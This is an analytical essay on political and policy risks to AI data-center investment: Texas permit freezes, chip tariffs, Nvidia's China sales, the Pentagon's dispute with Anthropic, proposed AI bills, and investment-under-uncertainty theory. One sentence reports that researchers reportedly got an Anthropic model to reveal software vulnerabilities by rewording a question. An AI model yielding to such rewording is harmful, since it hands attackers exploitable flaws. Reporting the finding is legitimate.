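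The pause on Texas data center approvals that began in August 2026 could last a few months or more than a year. If ERCOT and the water board finish on time, Abbott could lift his orders in December, and approvals could resume for a few weeks before Hinojosa takes office. *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026) describes a moratorium lasting until the Legislature meets in January. But a session runs for up to 140 days, and most Texas laws take effect about 90 days after it ends. If Hinojosa waits for new protections to take effect, the pause could last until the end of August 2027, nearly thirteen months in total.

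### How much building is at risk

Wells Fargo estimates that 27% of planned US data center capacity is in Texas, a figure that Mollman takes from CNBC. CNN puts it at a quarter. The loss to the country as a whole depends on how many Texas projects fail and how many of those move to another state:

share of US building lost = Texas's share × share of Texas projects lost × (1 − share that moves)

If Texas, which has 27% of the country's planned building, lost half its projects and half of those moved to other states, the country would lose 6.75% of planned building. If none moved, it would lose 13.5%.

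Neither loss would make spending fall below its 2026 level, because each is smaller than the $200 billion increase that Capital Economics expects from the hyperscalers in 2027. The table below shows the firm's $1 trillion forecast for 2027 reduced in proportion to the lost capacity.

| Case | US building lost | Spending in 2027 | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Texas lost, 80% of it moves | 2.7% | $973 billion | +22% |
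| Half of Texas lost, half of it moves | 6.75% | $933 billion | +17% |
| Half of Texas lost, none moves | 13.5% | $865 billion | +8% |
| 45% of US capacity frozen, half of it moves | 22.5% | $775 billion | −3% |
| 45% of US capacity frozen, none moves | 45% | $550 billion | −31% |

The 45% comes from secondhand reports of a Goldman Sachs estimate of how much capacity moratoria could freeze, so it deserves less trust than the Wells Fargo figure. Freezing that much would require moratoria in Texas and several other large states. The same reports attribute to Goldman a rule of thumb that each 10% cut in Texas lowers total AI capital spending by 1.6%, so a 50% cut there would lower it by 8%. That is consistent with the Wells Fargo share if about 40% of the lost projects move elsewhere, or if Goldman's total includes a lot of spending outside the United States.

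These figures probably overstate the damage in 2027. The hyperscalers also build abroad, and a freeze on approvals takes time to reduce spending, as the forecasts by Brandsaas and colleagues showed. A Texas freeze would do the most damage in 2028 or later.

Much of the capacity caught in the freeze was also never going to be built. ERCOT's queue held requests for 474 gigawatts in August, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. About 90% of that, or roughly 427 gigawatts, was for data centers, more than twice the 183 gigawatts Van Nieuwerburgh expects the whole country to complete by 2032. Developers often request power at several sites and build at one, so an audit might remove half the queue without preventing any data center from being built in Texas. It could even help serious developers by reducing competition for power lines.

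The calculation is weakest in its assumption about the share of frozen projects that would move to other states. If only Texas tightens its rules, most of the projects should find sites elsewhere. But The Texas Tribune (2026) cites figures from Aterio, a company that tracks industrial development, that show only Texas and Virginia had more than 100 active projects in March, so a developer leaving Texas may find fewer utilities ready for a large campus. New York has a one-year pause, and Pennsylvania has its new rules. Each state that tightens its rules sends more developers to the remaining states, which gives voters there more to object to. In the 45% case, about 56% of the frozen projects would have to move to keep 2027 spending level with 2026, and they would have far fewer places to go.

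### Whether the backlash could end the boom

In *The new existential threat to AI*, an Axios column from August, VandeHei and Allen (2026) call public opposition to data centers the most immediate danger to AI. In the chain of events they describe, voters revolt over electricity bills, water and jobs. Democrats compete to impose restrictions, and frightened Republicans abandon the industry. Fewer data centers get built, so AI companies run short of computing power. Investors then start to doubt the spending and borrowing that depended on constant growth.

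The political half of this prediction has held up well. Since August, Texas has stopped issuing permits, voters have passed nearly every restriction put to them, and a candidate who promised a moratorium has won the governorship of a state that last had a Democratic governor in 1995. Most of the economic half has not yet happened. Investors were alarmed for a day after the midterms, but no hyperscaler had cut its plans by then. VandeHei and Allen also cite a Financial Times finding that six hyperscalers have nearly $1.5 trillion in purchase commitments and a similar amount in lease obligations. These obligations make a sudden drop in spending less likely, since the companies have to pay anyway, but they also make a long freeze more dangerous, because the chips will arrive even if the companies have nowhere to plug them in.

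Other people expect the backlash to change where data centers are built and how much they cost, but not to reduce demand for them. Dan Ives, a technology analyst who was urging clients to buy the shares, told Mollman that investors were behaving as if the midterms would end the build-out, "and it will not!" The Data Center Coalition, the industry's lobby, said it remained committed to expansion but did not say whether any of its members were delaying projects.

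The better argument for their view is that developers can afford to pay communities for their consent. If the developer of an $8.2 billion campus gave 1% of its cost to a county with 10,000 households, each household would get $8,200. Trump suggested in October that companies pay communities a "dividend", and Meta has announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments. Developers could also meet most of what Abbott and Hinojosa have asked for by spending money, for example on power lines or union workers. It is harder to buy the consent of someone who fears that AI will take her job, or of a farmer whose well might run dry. A statewide moratorium also prevents developers from building in a county that would accept their money.

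Limits on building could also prolong the boom. Investment booms often end in overcapacity, when everyone's projects open at once and prices collapse. If moratoria slow construction, supply may stay closer to demand, and existing data center owners can charge more, as CoreWeave did in the summer of 2026.

How much data center owners gain from a shortage depends on how customers react to higher prices. Suppose capacity falls 7% short of plan. If customers cut their use by 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, prices have to rise about 14% to balance supply and demand, and the industry's total revenue rises about 6% even though it sells less. If customers cut their use by 2% for each 1% rise in price, prices rise only 3.5% and total revenue falls nearly 4%. Owners of existing data centers gain in both cases. With the 14% price rise, a cluster that was going to earn 30 a year would earn at least 34.

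Even if limits on building help the owners of existing data centers, they would hurt other parts of the industry. Nvidia sells chips to new data centers, so a slower build-out would reduce its sales. AI developers that rent computing power would get less of it at a higher price, and they are among the companies that most need their revenue to grow on schedule. If one of them failed, the data center owner it rents from would lose a customer, even if data centers were scarce.

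## Tariffs, export controls and government action against single companies

State and local officials largely decide where a data center can open. The federal government has more power over what the chips inside it cost, where Nvidia can sell them, and whether an AI developer can keep its models online. Between April 2025 and late 2026, it used all of these powers and often changed its decisions within weeks.

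### How policy enters an investor's estimate

A tariff that everyone expects to last is a known cost, which investors add to the price of the equipment. According to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), an analysis by the technology lobby group CCIA, a 25% tariff on chips and servers would act like a 15.6% tax on building a data center. For the five-year cluster described earlier, which costs 100 and earns 30 a year, this would turn a gain of 13.7 into a loss of 1.9. The owner could raise its income to 30.5 a year to break even, or to 34.1 to recover the whole gain. Such increases are quite feasible in a shortage, as CoreWeave's price rises in the summer of 2026 showed.

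If the rule keeps changing, investors have to weigh each possible version by how likely it is. With an even chance of the tariff, the cluster gains 5.9 on average, and the average stays positive unless the chance of the tariff is above 88%. But the actual result will be either a gain of 13.7 or a loss of 1.9, and the owner may find out which only after ordering the servers.

Officials can also act against a single company, under laws that leave them a lot of discretion. Investors can't look up this risk as they can a tariff rate, so they have to guess the chance each year that the government will take away some or all of the company's income. They can protect themselves by owning shares in several AI companies, because competitors will probably pick up the customers of whichever one the government punishes, but owning several doesn't protect them against a tariff that all of the companies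 pay.

### Tariffs on chips and servers

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on most US trading partners, including 32% on goods from Taiwan. He exempted chips, but not the servers that contain them. On April 11, after a steep fall in share prices, he exempted servers as well. In August he said he would put a 100% tariff on imported chips, except for companies that manufactured in the United States, but he never imposed it.

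Importers challenged the April tariffs in court. The Court of International Trade ruled for them in May 2025, and an appeals court agreed in August. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the emergency law Trump had relied on did not authorize tariffs. The ruling did little for AI companies because their servers were already exempt and Trump had by then started taxing chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, a separate law that lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds.

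The Section 232 tariff of January 14, 2026 is 25%, but it applies only to a narrow range of advanced chips and exempts those imported for US data centers. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reported that the US imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, largely free of the tariff. A 25% tariff on all of them would have cost about $36 billion, or $72 billion at an annual rate, which is 9% of what Capital Economics expects the hyperscalers to spend in 2026. The exemption covers only data centers above 100 megawatts, so it helps the hyperscalers more than the owners of small sites.

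The exemption from the US semiconductor tariff may not last. A review that could end it was due on July 1, but the administration had not published one by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Reports that month suggested officials might drop the exemption and tax servers directly (Tom's Hardware, *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that companies committing to manufacture in the United States would escape a broader chip tariff (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

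On October 23, the exemption was still in force and under review. CCIA also warned that a decision might be only weeks away on another set of tariffs under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. These tariffs would target excess manufacturing capacity abroad. A company that ordered servers that week for delivery in 2027 could not know what it would pay for them.

CCIA estimates that a 25% tariff on data center chips and servers would cost the United States about $180 billion a year in lost investment and output. Its members would pay the tariff, so it has an incentive to estimate high. Its June estimate was $90 billion, and the figure doubled partly because CCIA assumed a larger build-out. But even if all $180 billion came out of the hyperscalers' spending, they would still spend about $820 billion in 2027, slightly more than in 2026, so the tariff would stop the boom's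 growth but not reverse it.

Large data centers have so far mostly escaped the tariffs, though their owners have had to consider possible rates of up to 100% on the chips they buy. The hyperscalers still doubled their spending in 2026.

### Nvidia's sales to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that complied with the rules, and the H20 was the main one. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter, for stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had already agreed to buy. It also lost $2.5 billion of sales that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion in the next.

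The ban lasted about three months. In July, Nvidia said the U.S. government had promised to grant licenses, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from licensed sales. Few sales followed, because Chinese officials were by then discouraging companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), published eight days later, included a warning that this policy could "easily and rapidly change". In January the government began to consider license applications case by case. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the government took its share by requiring chips bound from Taiwan to China to pass through the United States, so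 that it could charge a 25% import tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the charge was not called an export tax.

Washington approved chip sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong in November pending permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, a day after the US government issued new export rules, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She did not give a reason or say how long the halt would last.

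| Date | Terms for Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 needs a license, which in practice stops sales |
| July–August 2025 | H20 licenses promised, with 15% of revenue going to the US government |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow H200 sales |
| January 2026 | H200 licenses considered one by one, with a 25% tariff on chips passing through the US |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops H200 shipments |

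An investor trying to value Nvidia's Chinese business would have had to revise the estimate at almost every step, but that business mattered less and less to the company as a whole. Nvidia's total revenue grew from $44.1 billion in the quarter of the H20 charge to $81.6 billion a year later. The $2.4 billion it earned from licensed sales to China is about 3% of the later figure. Nvidia has also left Chinese data center sales out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), so the forecast doesn't depend on those sales resuming.

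Export controls are also unlikely to end the AI boom, because the boom is mostly American. If Nvidia can't sell advanced chips in China, it can use the manufacturing capacity to make chips for the hyperscalers, as long as they want more than it can make. The controls would do more harm in a glut, when Nvidia would need the Chinese customers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic let the US military use its Claude models, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's new title for the defense secretary), told his department to put "any lawful use" clauses into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. Anthropic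 refused on February 26. Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3, and on March 6 his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Lin's ruling remains in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

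The appeals judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the law to stop hostile states and saboteurs. The majority held that the company's motives were irrelevant (CCIA, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces the terms of its contract. If the majority is right, the Pentagon could label any other AI company a supply-chain risk for limiting how the military may use its models.

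The ruling may be overturned. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panel decisions that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

In June, three days after Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic took both models offline worldwide. Amazon researchers had reportedly found that they could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rewording a question, and had told the White House, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that the dispute would end within 48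 hours and that another would follow six weeks later. But the models were offline for 19 days, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*.

Anthropic's figures show no clear damage. Its annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion around the start of June (Particle News, *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*). Its valuation rose from about $380 billion to $965 billion over roughly the same period. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price the company was worth about $1.75 trillion.

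Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, when it took in $16.8 billion. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames stronger competition, unpopular models and perhaps the summer season. The Commerce order is also an unlikely cause because the 19 days fell almost entirely in the second quarter. Losing all revenue for those 19 days would have cost Anthropic about $2.4 billion, and the real loss must have been much smaller because its older models stayed on sale. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus.

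The effect is small partly because the Pentagon's designation is narrow. Amodei pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it covers only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Anthropic's own Pentagon contract was worth roughly $200 million, or less than 2% of its annualized revenue in February.

Still, Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute, and nobody can observe that. It warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to avoid lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that customers have done any of these things. The share sale is better evidence of the dispute's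 effect, because the buyers knew about the designation and the June order and still paid more than Anthropic had originally asked.

### What a small chance of seizure costs

Anthropic also listed nationalization among its risks. Even if this is very unlikely, it can take a surprising amount off a company's value.

Suppose a company will pay its owners 1 next year, and the payment will grow by 4% a year forever. If investors demand a return of 8%, the company is worth

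value = first payment ÷ (discount rate − growth rate) = 1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04) = 25

or 25 times its yearly income. Now add a 1% chance each year that the government takes the company and pays nothing. The expected payments now grow by only about 3% a year, because each year there is a 1% chance that they stop for good. The value falls to

1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04 + 0.01) = 20

which is a fifth less. (The exact answer is slightly below 20.) The company would probably survive for decades, and the chance of losing it within ten years is under 10%. The effect is so large because half of the original value comes from payments more than 18 years away, and the risk accumulates over all those years.

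The five-year cluster is much less sensitive to the risk of seizure. A 1% yearly chance lowers the value of its income from 113.7 to 110.6, so it remains a good investment.

| Yearly chance of seizure | Value of the growing company | Fall | Value of the cluster's income | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | – | 113.7 | – |
| 0.5% | 22.2 | 11% | 112.1 | 1% |
| 1% | 20.0 | 20% | 110.6 | 3% |
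| 2% | 16.7 | 33% | 107.5 | 5% |
| 4% | 12.5 | 50% | 101.6 | 11% |

Fear of government action could halve an AI developer's share price while new data centers still looked profitable. The data centers would become less profitable later if the developers that rent them could no longer raise money.

The calculation assumes that the danger lasts forever. If investors expect it to end with the current president's term, in two years, the company loses about 2% of its value instead of 20%. The calculation also assumes that shareholders get nothing if the company is nationalized, but the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so they would get something back. They have less protection against an order like the one in June, because the government can stop a company from selling a product without taking any of its property.

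Small, repeated interventions can do as much harm as a remote chance of seizure. If the government took an action each year that permanently cut a company's income by 1%, growth would fall from 4% to about 3%, and the value would again drop to about 20. Linthicum predicts a new dispute every few weeks. That would be very bad for shareholders if each dispute permanently drove away some customers, but mostly a nuisance if the customers came back every time, as they seem to have done in 2026.

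### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards, so the power to block models is probably its most important part for investors.

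MONITOR would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Suppose a model costs 100 to train and earns 15 a month, after running costs, for the ten months before a competitor overtakes it, making a profit of 50. If approval takes two months and the competitor still arrives on time, the model earns for only eight months and the profit falls to 20. But the competitor would normally need approval too. If both models come out two months late, the developer still gets ten months of sales and loses much less. A review therefore reduces profits most if it is slower for some companies than for others, or if a competitor abroad can avoid it.

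SAFE AI would make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to other people. Developers could treat ordinary claims as a known cost and buy insurance, but that wouldn't work for a catastrophe. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover one. A claim larger than the company's value would wipe out its shareholders, so for them this liability is similar to the small yearly chance of seizure.

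The same draft would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. This could be the most expensive measure for investors, who are paying for growth. In the formula above, cutting a company's growth from 4% to 3% costs its owners as much as a 1% chance of seizure. Developers would also still owe money for computing power they had ordered expecting faster progress. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion.

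A limit that applied to every developer, however, might be good for them. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. An industry-wide limit would ease some of this pressure, and developers could earn money from each model for longer before having to replace it. It would be bad for Nvidia, which profits from the race between developers.

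None of this is likely to become law soon. *US political divisions cloud AI industry outlook* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report after the midterms that AI legislation would face "steep odds" while Trump is president. Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

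If the next president signed SAFE AI in early 2029, most of it would not take effect until mid-2030, because the draft allows 18 months for preparation. By then, a cluster that opens at the start of 2027 will have earned three and a half of its five years of income. The bills are a bigger worry for shareholders, whose companies depend on profits in the 2030s. Serious harm caused by an AI system could speed up legislation, and Democrats will be able to use their committees to question AI executives and have proposals ready in case that happens.

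### Favors and reversals

Optimists can reply that Washington has mostly supported the industry. Trump exempted servers from his tariffs after nine days, lifted the H20 ban after three months and then let Nvidia sell a better chip. The Commerce Department let Anthropic's models back online after 19 days. The president also stands in the way of the bills that AI companies fear most.

Many of these favors only gave companies back what they had before. Nvidia could sell the H20 freely until April 2025, and afterwards it had to pay 15% for permission. A server exemption spares companies a 25% tariff, but leaves them no better off than if there had been no tariff. A reversal also doesn't undo all the damage. By the time Nvidia could apply for H20 licenses again, it had written off billions of dollars of supplies and Chinese officials were steering its customers elsewhere.

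But the damage has been small, as the optimists argue. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge and the cost of Anthropic's 19 days offline are minor compared with what the hyperscalers spend in a year. The federal government has created a great deal of uncertainty since April 2025, but it hasn't reduced the industry's returns much.

That could change fastest if the president ended the tariff exemption for servers, which doesn't require approval from Congress. At the import levels of early 2026, the exemption saves data center owners up to $72 billion a year, far more than any of the penalties has cost.

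## When uncertainty makes companies wait and when it makes them hurry

A company that can't predict the rules may put off investing until it knows more. If enough companies did that, uncertainty could end the AI boom even if no government passed a harmful law. But a company that waits may lose customers, sites and power connections to a rival that doesn't. Whether a company waits or hurries depends mostly on how much it would lose by waiting.

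### The value of waiting

Suppose a data center costs 100 to build. It will be worth 150 if the government settles on permissive rules, which has a 60% chance, and 50 if it settles on strict ones. Building now gains 10 on average:

0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 50 − 100 = 10

That looks like a reason to build. But if the government will decide within a year, the company can wait and build only if the rules are permissive. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting gains

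0.6 × (150 − 100) ÷ 1.1 = 27.3

so the company waits. The delay costs it 2.7, but it avoids a 40% chance of losing 50, which is worth 20.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned this comparison into a general rule, three years before a journal published the work and long before he chaired the Federal Reserve. A company should make an investment it cannot undo only if

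cost of delay > chance that news will reveal a mistake × size of the mistake

Only bad news appears on the right-hand side. In the example, the value under permissive rules would have to rise from 150 to about 467 to make building at once the better choice. A much smaller change is enough if the strict rules are softened, because the company should build now if the data center would still be worth 94 under them. A government that wants investment may therefore achieve more by limiting the worst case than by promising favors.

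Bernanke's example was an energy cartel that might or might not last. Companies can buy machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, and both kinds are profitable whether or not the cartel survives. Suppose the cartel has an even chance of surviving another period, and companies value next period's income at 90% of this period's. They then buy neither machine if the wrong choice would earn less than 82% of what the right one would. Once the cartel has lasted long enough to look permanent, they quickly spend the money they held back, so the theory predicts that uncertainty causes a pause in investment followed by a rebound.

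Waiting also makes sense only if a company expects to learn something soon. If the odds in the data center example were still 60 to 40 after a year, waiting would gain only 9.1 and the company should build now. Permanent political chaos may make a data center not worth building, but it gives less reason to delay than a single pending decision with a known date. Texas after the November 2026 election is closer to the case of a single pending decision, since a developer who waits for the Legislature to finish its session in mid-2027 will learn a lot.

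Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) extends the theory to projects whose value rises and falls all the time. A company should invest when

value of the project ≥ cost × β ÷ (β − 1)

where β depends on the interest rate, on how much the value fluctuates, and on the share of the value that the company loses each year by not having built. With an interest rate of 4%, yearly fluctuations of about 20% and a yearly loss of 4%, β is 2, so the project must be worth twice its cost. If the yearly loss is 20%, β rises to about 9.2 and the project need only be worth 1.12 times its cost. Much of the disagreement over whether AI companies will wait is really about the size of this loss.

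### What a possible reversal costs

Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, showed that doubt about whether a policy will last can act like a tax. He considered a reform that makes an industry more profitable but might be reversed. To move their money into the industry, investors need an extra yearly return of about

yearly chance of reversal × cost of getting in and out

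on top of the ordinary cost of moving. If getting in and out costs three-quarters of the investment, a 10% chance of reversal requires an extra 7.5 percentage points a year. A reform that raises returns by 10 points can even discourage investment if it replaces a stable policy and investors see more than a 13.3% yearly chance that it will collapse.

The cost of abandoning a data center depends on how widely the bad policy applies. If one county bans data centers, the owner can move the chips and lose mainly the building and power equipment, about 32% of the cost. A 10% yearly chance of such a ban then raises the annual return the owner needs by about 3.2 percentage points. But if a national policy makes AI chips less valuable everywhere, their resale price will fall too. Bernanke observed that a secondhand market doesn't make investment reversible for the economy as a whole, because somebody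 still has to own the machines.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that companies fear sudden rule changes more than regulation itself, since they routinely invest in heavily regulated places. A company can threaten to go elsewhere before it builds, but afterwards the government has the stronger position and can raise taxes or renegotiate access to land and power. Scholars call this the "obsolescing bargain". Companies respond by demanding higher returns, making shorter commitments or staying away. The report is mainly about developing countries, but the owner of a half-built data center campus in Texas has much the same problem.

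Some threatened policies, though, give companies a reason to hurry. A tariff on servers, for example, falls only on companies that haven't bought them yet. The five-year cluster described earlier gains 13.7 without a 25% tariff and loses 1.9 with it. If there is an even chance that the tariff arrives within a year, a company that waits gains 6.2 on average, while one that imports its servers now gains 13.7. A pause on permits has a similar effect, because companies that already have their permits can keep building and then benefit from the shortage.

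### Why a company might build anyway

Suppose rivals build while our company waits for the rules, and they take some of the value of its data center. If they would take more than about 21%, building now is better, even with a 40% chance of losing half the money.

*Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* describes Steven Grenadier's 1996 model of this kind of race. In the model, the first company to enter has the whole market until a second one arrives and takes half. If being first is worth more than waiting, both companies rush in and chance decides who leads. With many potential builders, a company that insists on a large margin of safety loses its place to one that accepts a smaller margin. The option to wait is then worth very little, and companies invest as soon as they expect to do slightly better than break even.

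But competition can also make companies more cautious. If permissive rules attract so many builders that the data center is worth only 110 instead of 150, and strict rules still leave it worth 50, building now loses 14 on average, so nobody builds until the rules are clear. Dixit and Pindyck make a similar point about competitive industries, where new entrants limit a company's gains from good news but don't reduce its losses from bad news. So competition speeds up investment only if early builders gain something that latecomers can't easily take from them.

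Nalin Kulatilaka and Enrico Perotti's *Strategic Growth Options* (1998) explains why uncertainty can encourage companies to invest early. A company that invests early can serve a growing market better, so some rivals stay out and others scale back. If this advantage is strong enough, uncertainty makes early investment more attractive, because the company gains more from a large market than it loses from a small one. Suppose its profit is the square of demand, because in a bigger market it sells more and earns more on each sale. Its profit is 100 if demand is certain to be 10, but averages 125 if demand is equally likely to be 5 or 15.

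The effect may be stronger where customers want to use what other customers use. Lin and Kulatilaka (2007), in *Strategic Growth Options in Network Industries*, found that an early commitment can persuade users to adopt a company's standard, and that this advantage often outweighs the benefit of waiting when uncertainty is high. But Perotti and Kulatilaka, in *Time-to-Market Capability as a Stackelberg Growth Option*, accept that the overall effect of uncertainty is often ambiguous, because it also makes the option to wait more valuable.

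These models fit uncertainty about demand better than uncertainty about policy. Demand for AI could turn out to be five times what a company expects. Policy uncertainty offers much less upside, because a friendly election result mostly leaves the company with the market it already had, while a hostile one could close part of that market.

Long construction times are another reason to start early. A company that begins building only after good news arrives will miss the first good years, while one that started earlier may be able to abandon the project before spending most of the money. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange developed this argument in 1996. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modified their model and found that uncertainty reduces investment if construction is quick, but that if construction takes long enough, some uncertainty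 increases investment and a lot reduces it.

We can split the cost of our data center into two stages. The company pays 32 now for the building and power equipment, then 68 for chips a year later, when it knows the rules and the site is ready to open. If the rules are strict, it abandons the building and loses 32 instead of 50. Waiting is still better if there are no rivals, but starting at once is now better if rivals would take just 14% of the value. If the first stage costs only 5, for land, permits and a place in the queue for power, the company should start at once even without rivals. Completing the cheap stages early lets developers wait before paying for the expensive ones, which helps explain why they had asked for far more power in Texas than they could ever use.

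Being second can have advantages too. Bernanke ended his paper by asking whether a company should buy today's computers or wait for better and cheaper ones, a question that still applies to AI chips. If a data center cost 100 today and 80 a year later, waiting would be a mistake only if rivals took at least 34% of its value.

| Case | Gain from starting now | Gain from waiting a year | Share rivals must take before starting now is better |
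|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 100 at once | 10.0 | 27.3 | 21% |
| Cost falls to 80 after a year | 10.0 | 38.2 | 34% |
| Pay 32 first, then 68 once the rules are known | 12.7 | 23.2 | 14% |
| Pay 5 first, then 95 once the rules are known | 25.0 | 24.5 | None |
| Rules are just as uncertain after a year | 10.0 | 9.1 | None |

### What companies have done in the past

The effect of policy uncertainty on investment is hard to measure because governments often take drastic action when the economy is already in trouble. Elections help because many happen on schedule whatever the economy is doing, a point Brandon Julio made in London Business School's *Looming US elections may slow corporate investments*. *Political uncertainty and corporate investment cycles* (Julio and Yook, 2012) found that companies around the world invested 4.8% less in election years than in other years, after accounting for economic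 conditions and the companies' growth opportunities. If the hyperscalers reacted like the average company in that study, they would cut about $38 billion from their expected 2026 spending of $800 billion.

Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion used Baker, Bloom and Davis's uncertainty index to study 10,278 American companies from 1987 to 2013. Szudejko's *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)* (2016) reports their estimate that doubling the index reduces investment rates by about 8.7% on average. Companies whose investments were harder to undo cut investment more, as the theory of waiting predicts. So did companies that depended on government spending. Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017) adds that the effect grew over the first four to five quarters and lasted for up to eight, after which companies invested more to catch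 up.

The index nearly tripled between October 2024 and March 2026. By Gulen and Ion's estimate, that should have reduced the average company's investment by about 13%. The hyperscalers should have cut by more than that, since data centers are hard to undo, but they were doubling their spending. They may have spent even more without the uncertainty, but if so, demand for AI more than offset its effect.

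In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), Baker, Bloom and Davis also tested their index against investment. They found that when policy uncertainty rose, companies that sold more to the government cut investment more, even after allowing for general nervousness in the stock market. Across the whole economy, a rise in the index as large as the one between 2005–2006 and 2011–2012 tended to precede a fall of about 6% in investment. They accept that this result may not be causal, because policymakers respond to the economy and often anticipate changes in it.

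Brexit may be the best modern case of one decision that left companies uncertain for years. *The impact of Brexit on UK firms* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) used a large survey of British companies to estimate that the prospect of leaving the European Union had reduced investment by about 11% in the three years after the June 2016 referendum. The fall took longer than forecasters had predicted at the time of the vote. Later work from the same project compared Britain with 33 similar countries whose economies had been growing at about the same rate before the referendum, as EconoFact explains. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) first estimated that investment was 12% to 18% lower by 2025 than it would have been without Brexit. A revised version narrowed this to 12% to 13%.

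Part of that loss came from weaker demand and from managers spending their time on Brexit, so uncertainty alone probably did less damage. Even a 13% reduction would leave the hyperscalers spending about $870 billion in 2027 instead of $1 trillion, still more than in 2026. Uncertainty would cause a lasting fall in AI spending only if it affected the hyperscalers much more than it did the companies in any of these studies, or if growth were already slowing.

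### Regime uncertainty in the 1930s

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in a 1997 article that uncertainty helped prolong the Great Depression. He believed that business owners in the second half of the 1930s feared President Roosevelt's government would go beyond higher taxes and new regulations and threaten private property itself. Higgs called this "regime uncertainty". As evidence, he cited surveys of business executives and the extra yield that investors demanded on long-term corporate bonds. He also argued that private investment recovered after World War II because the fear had passed.

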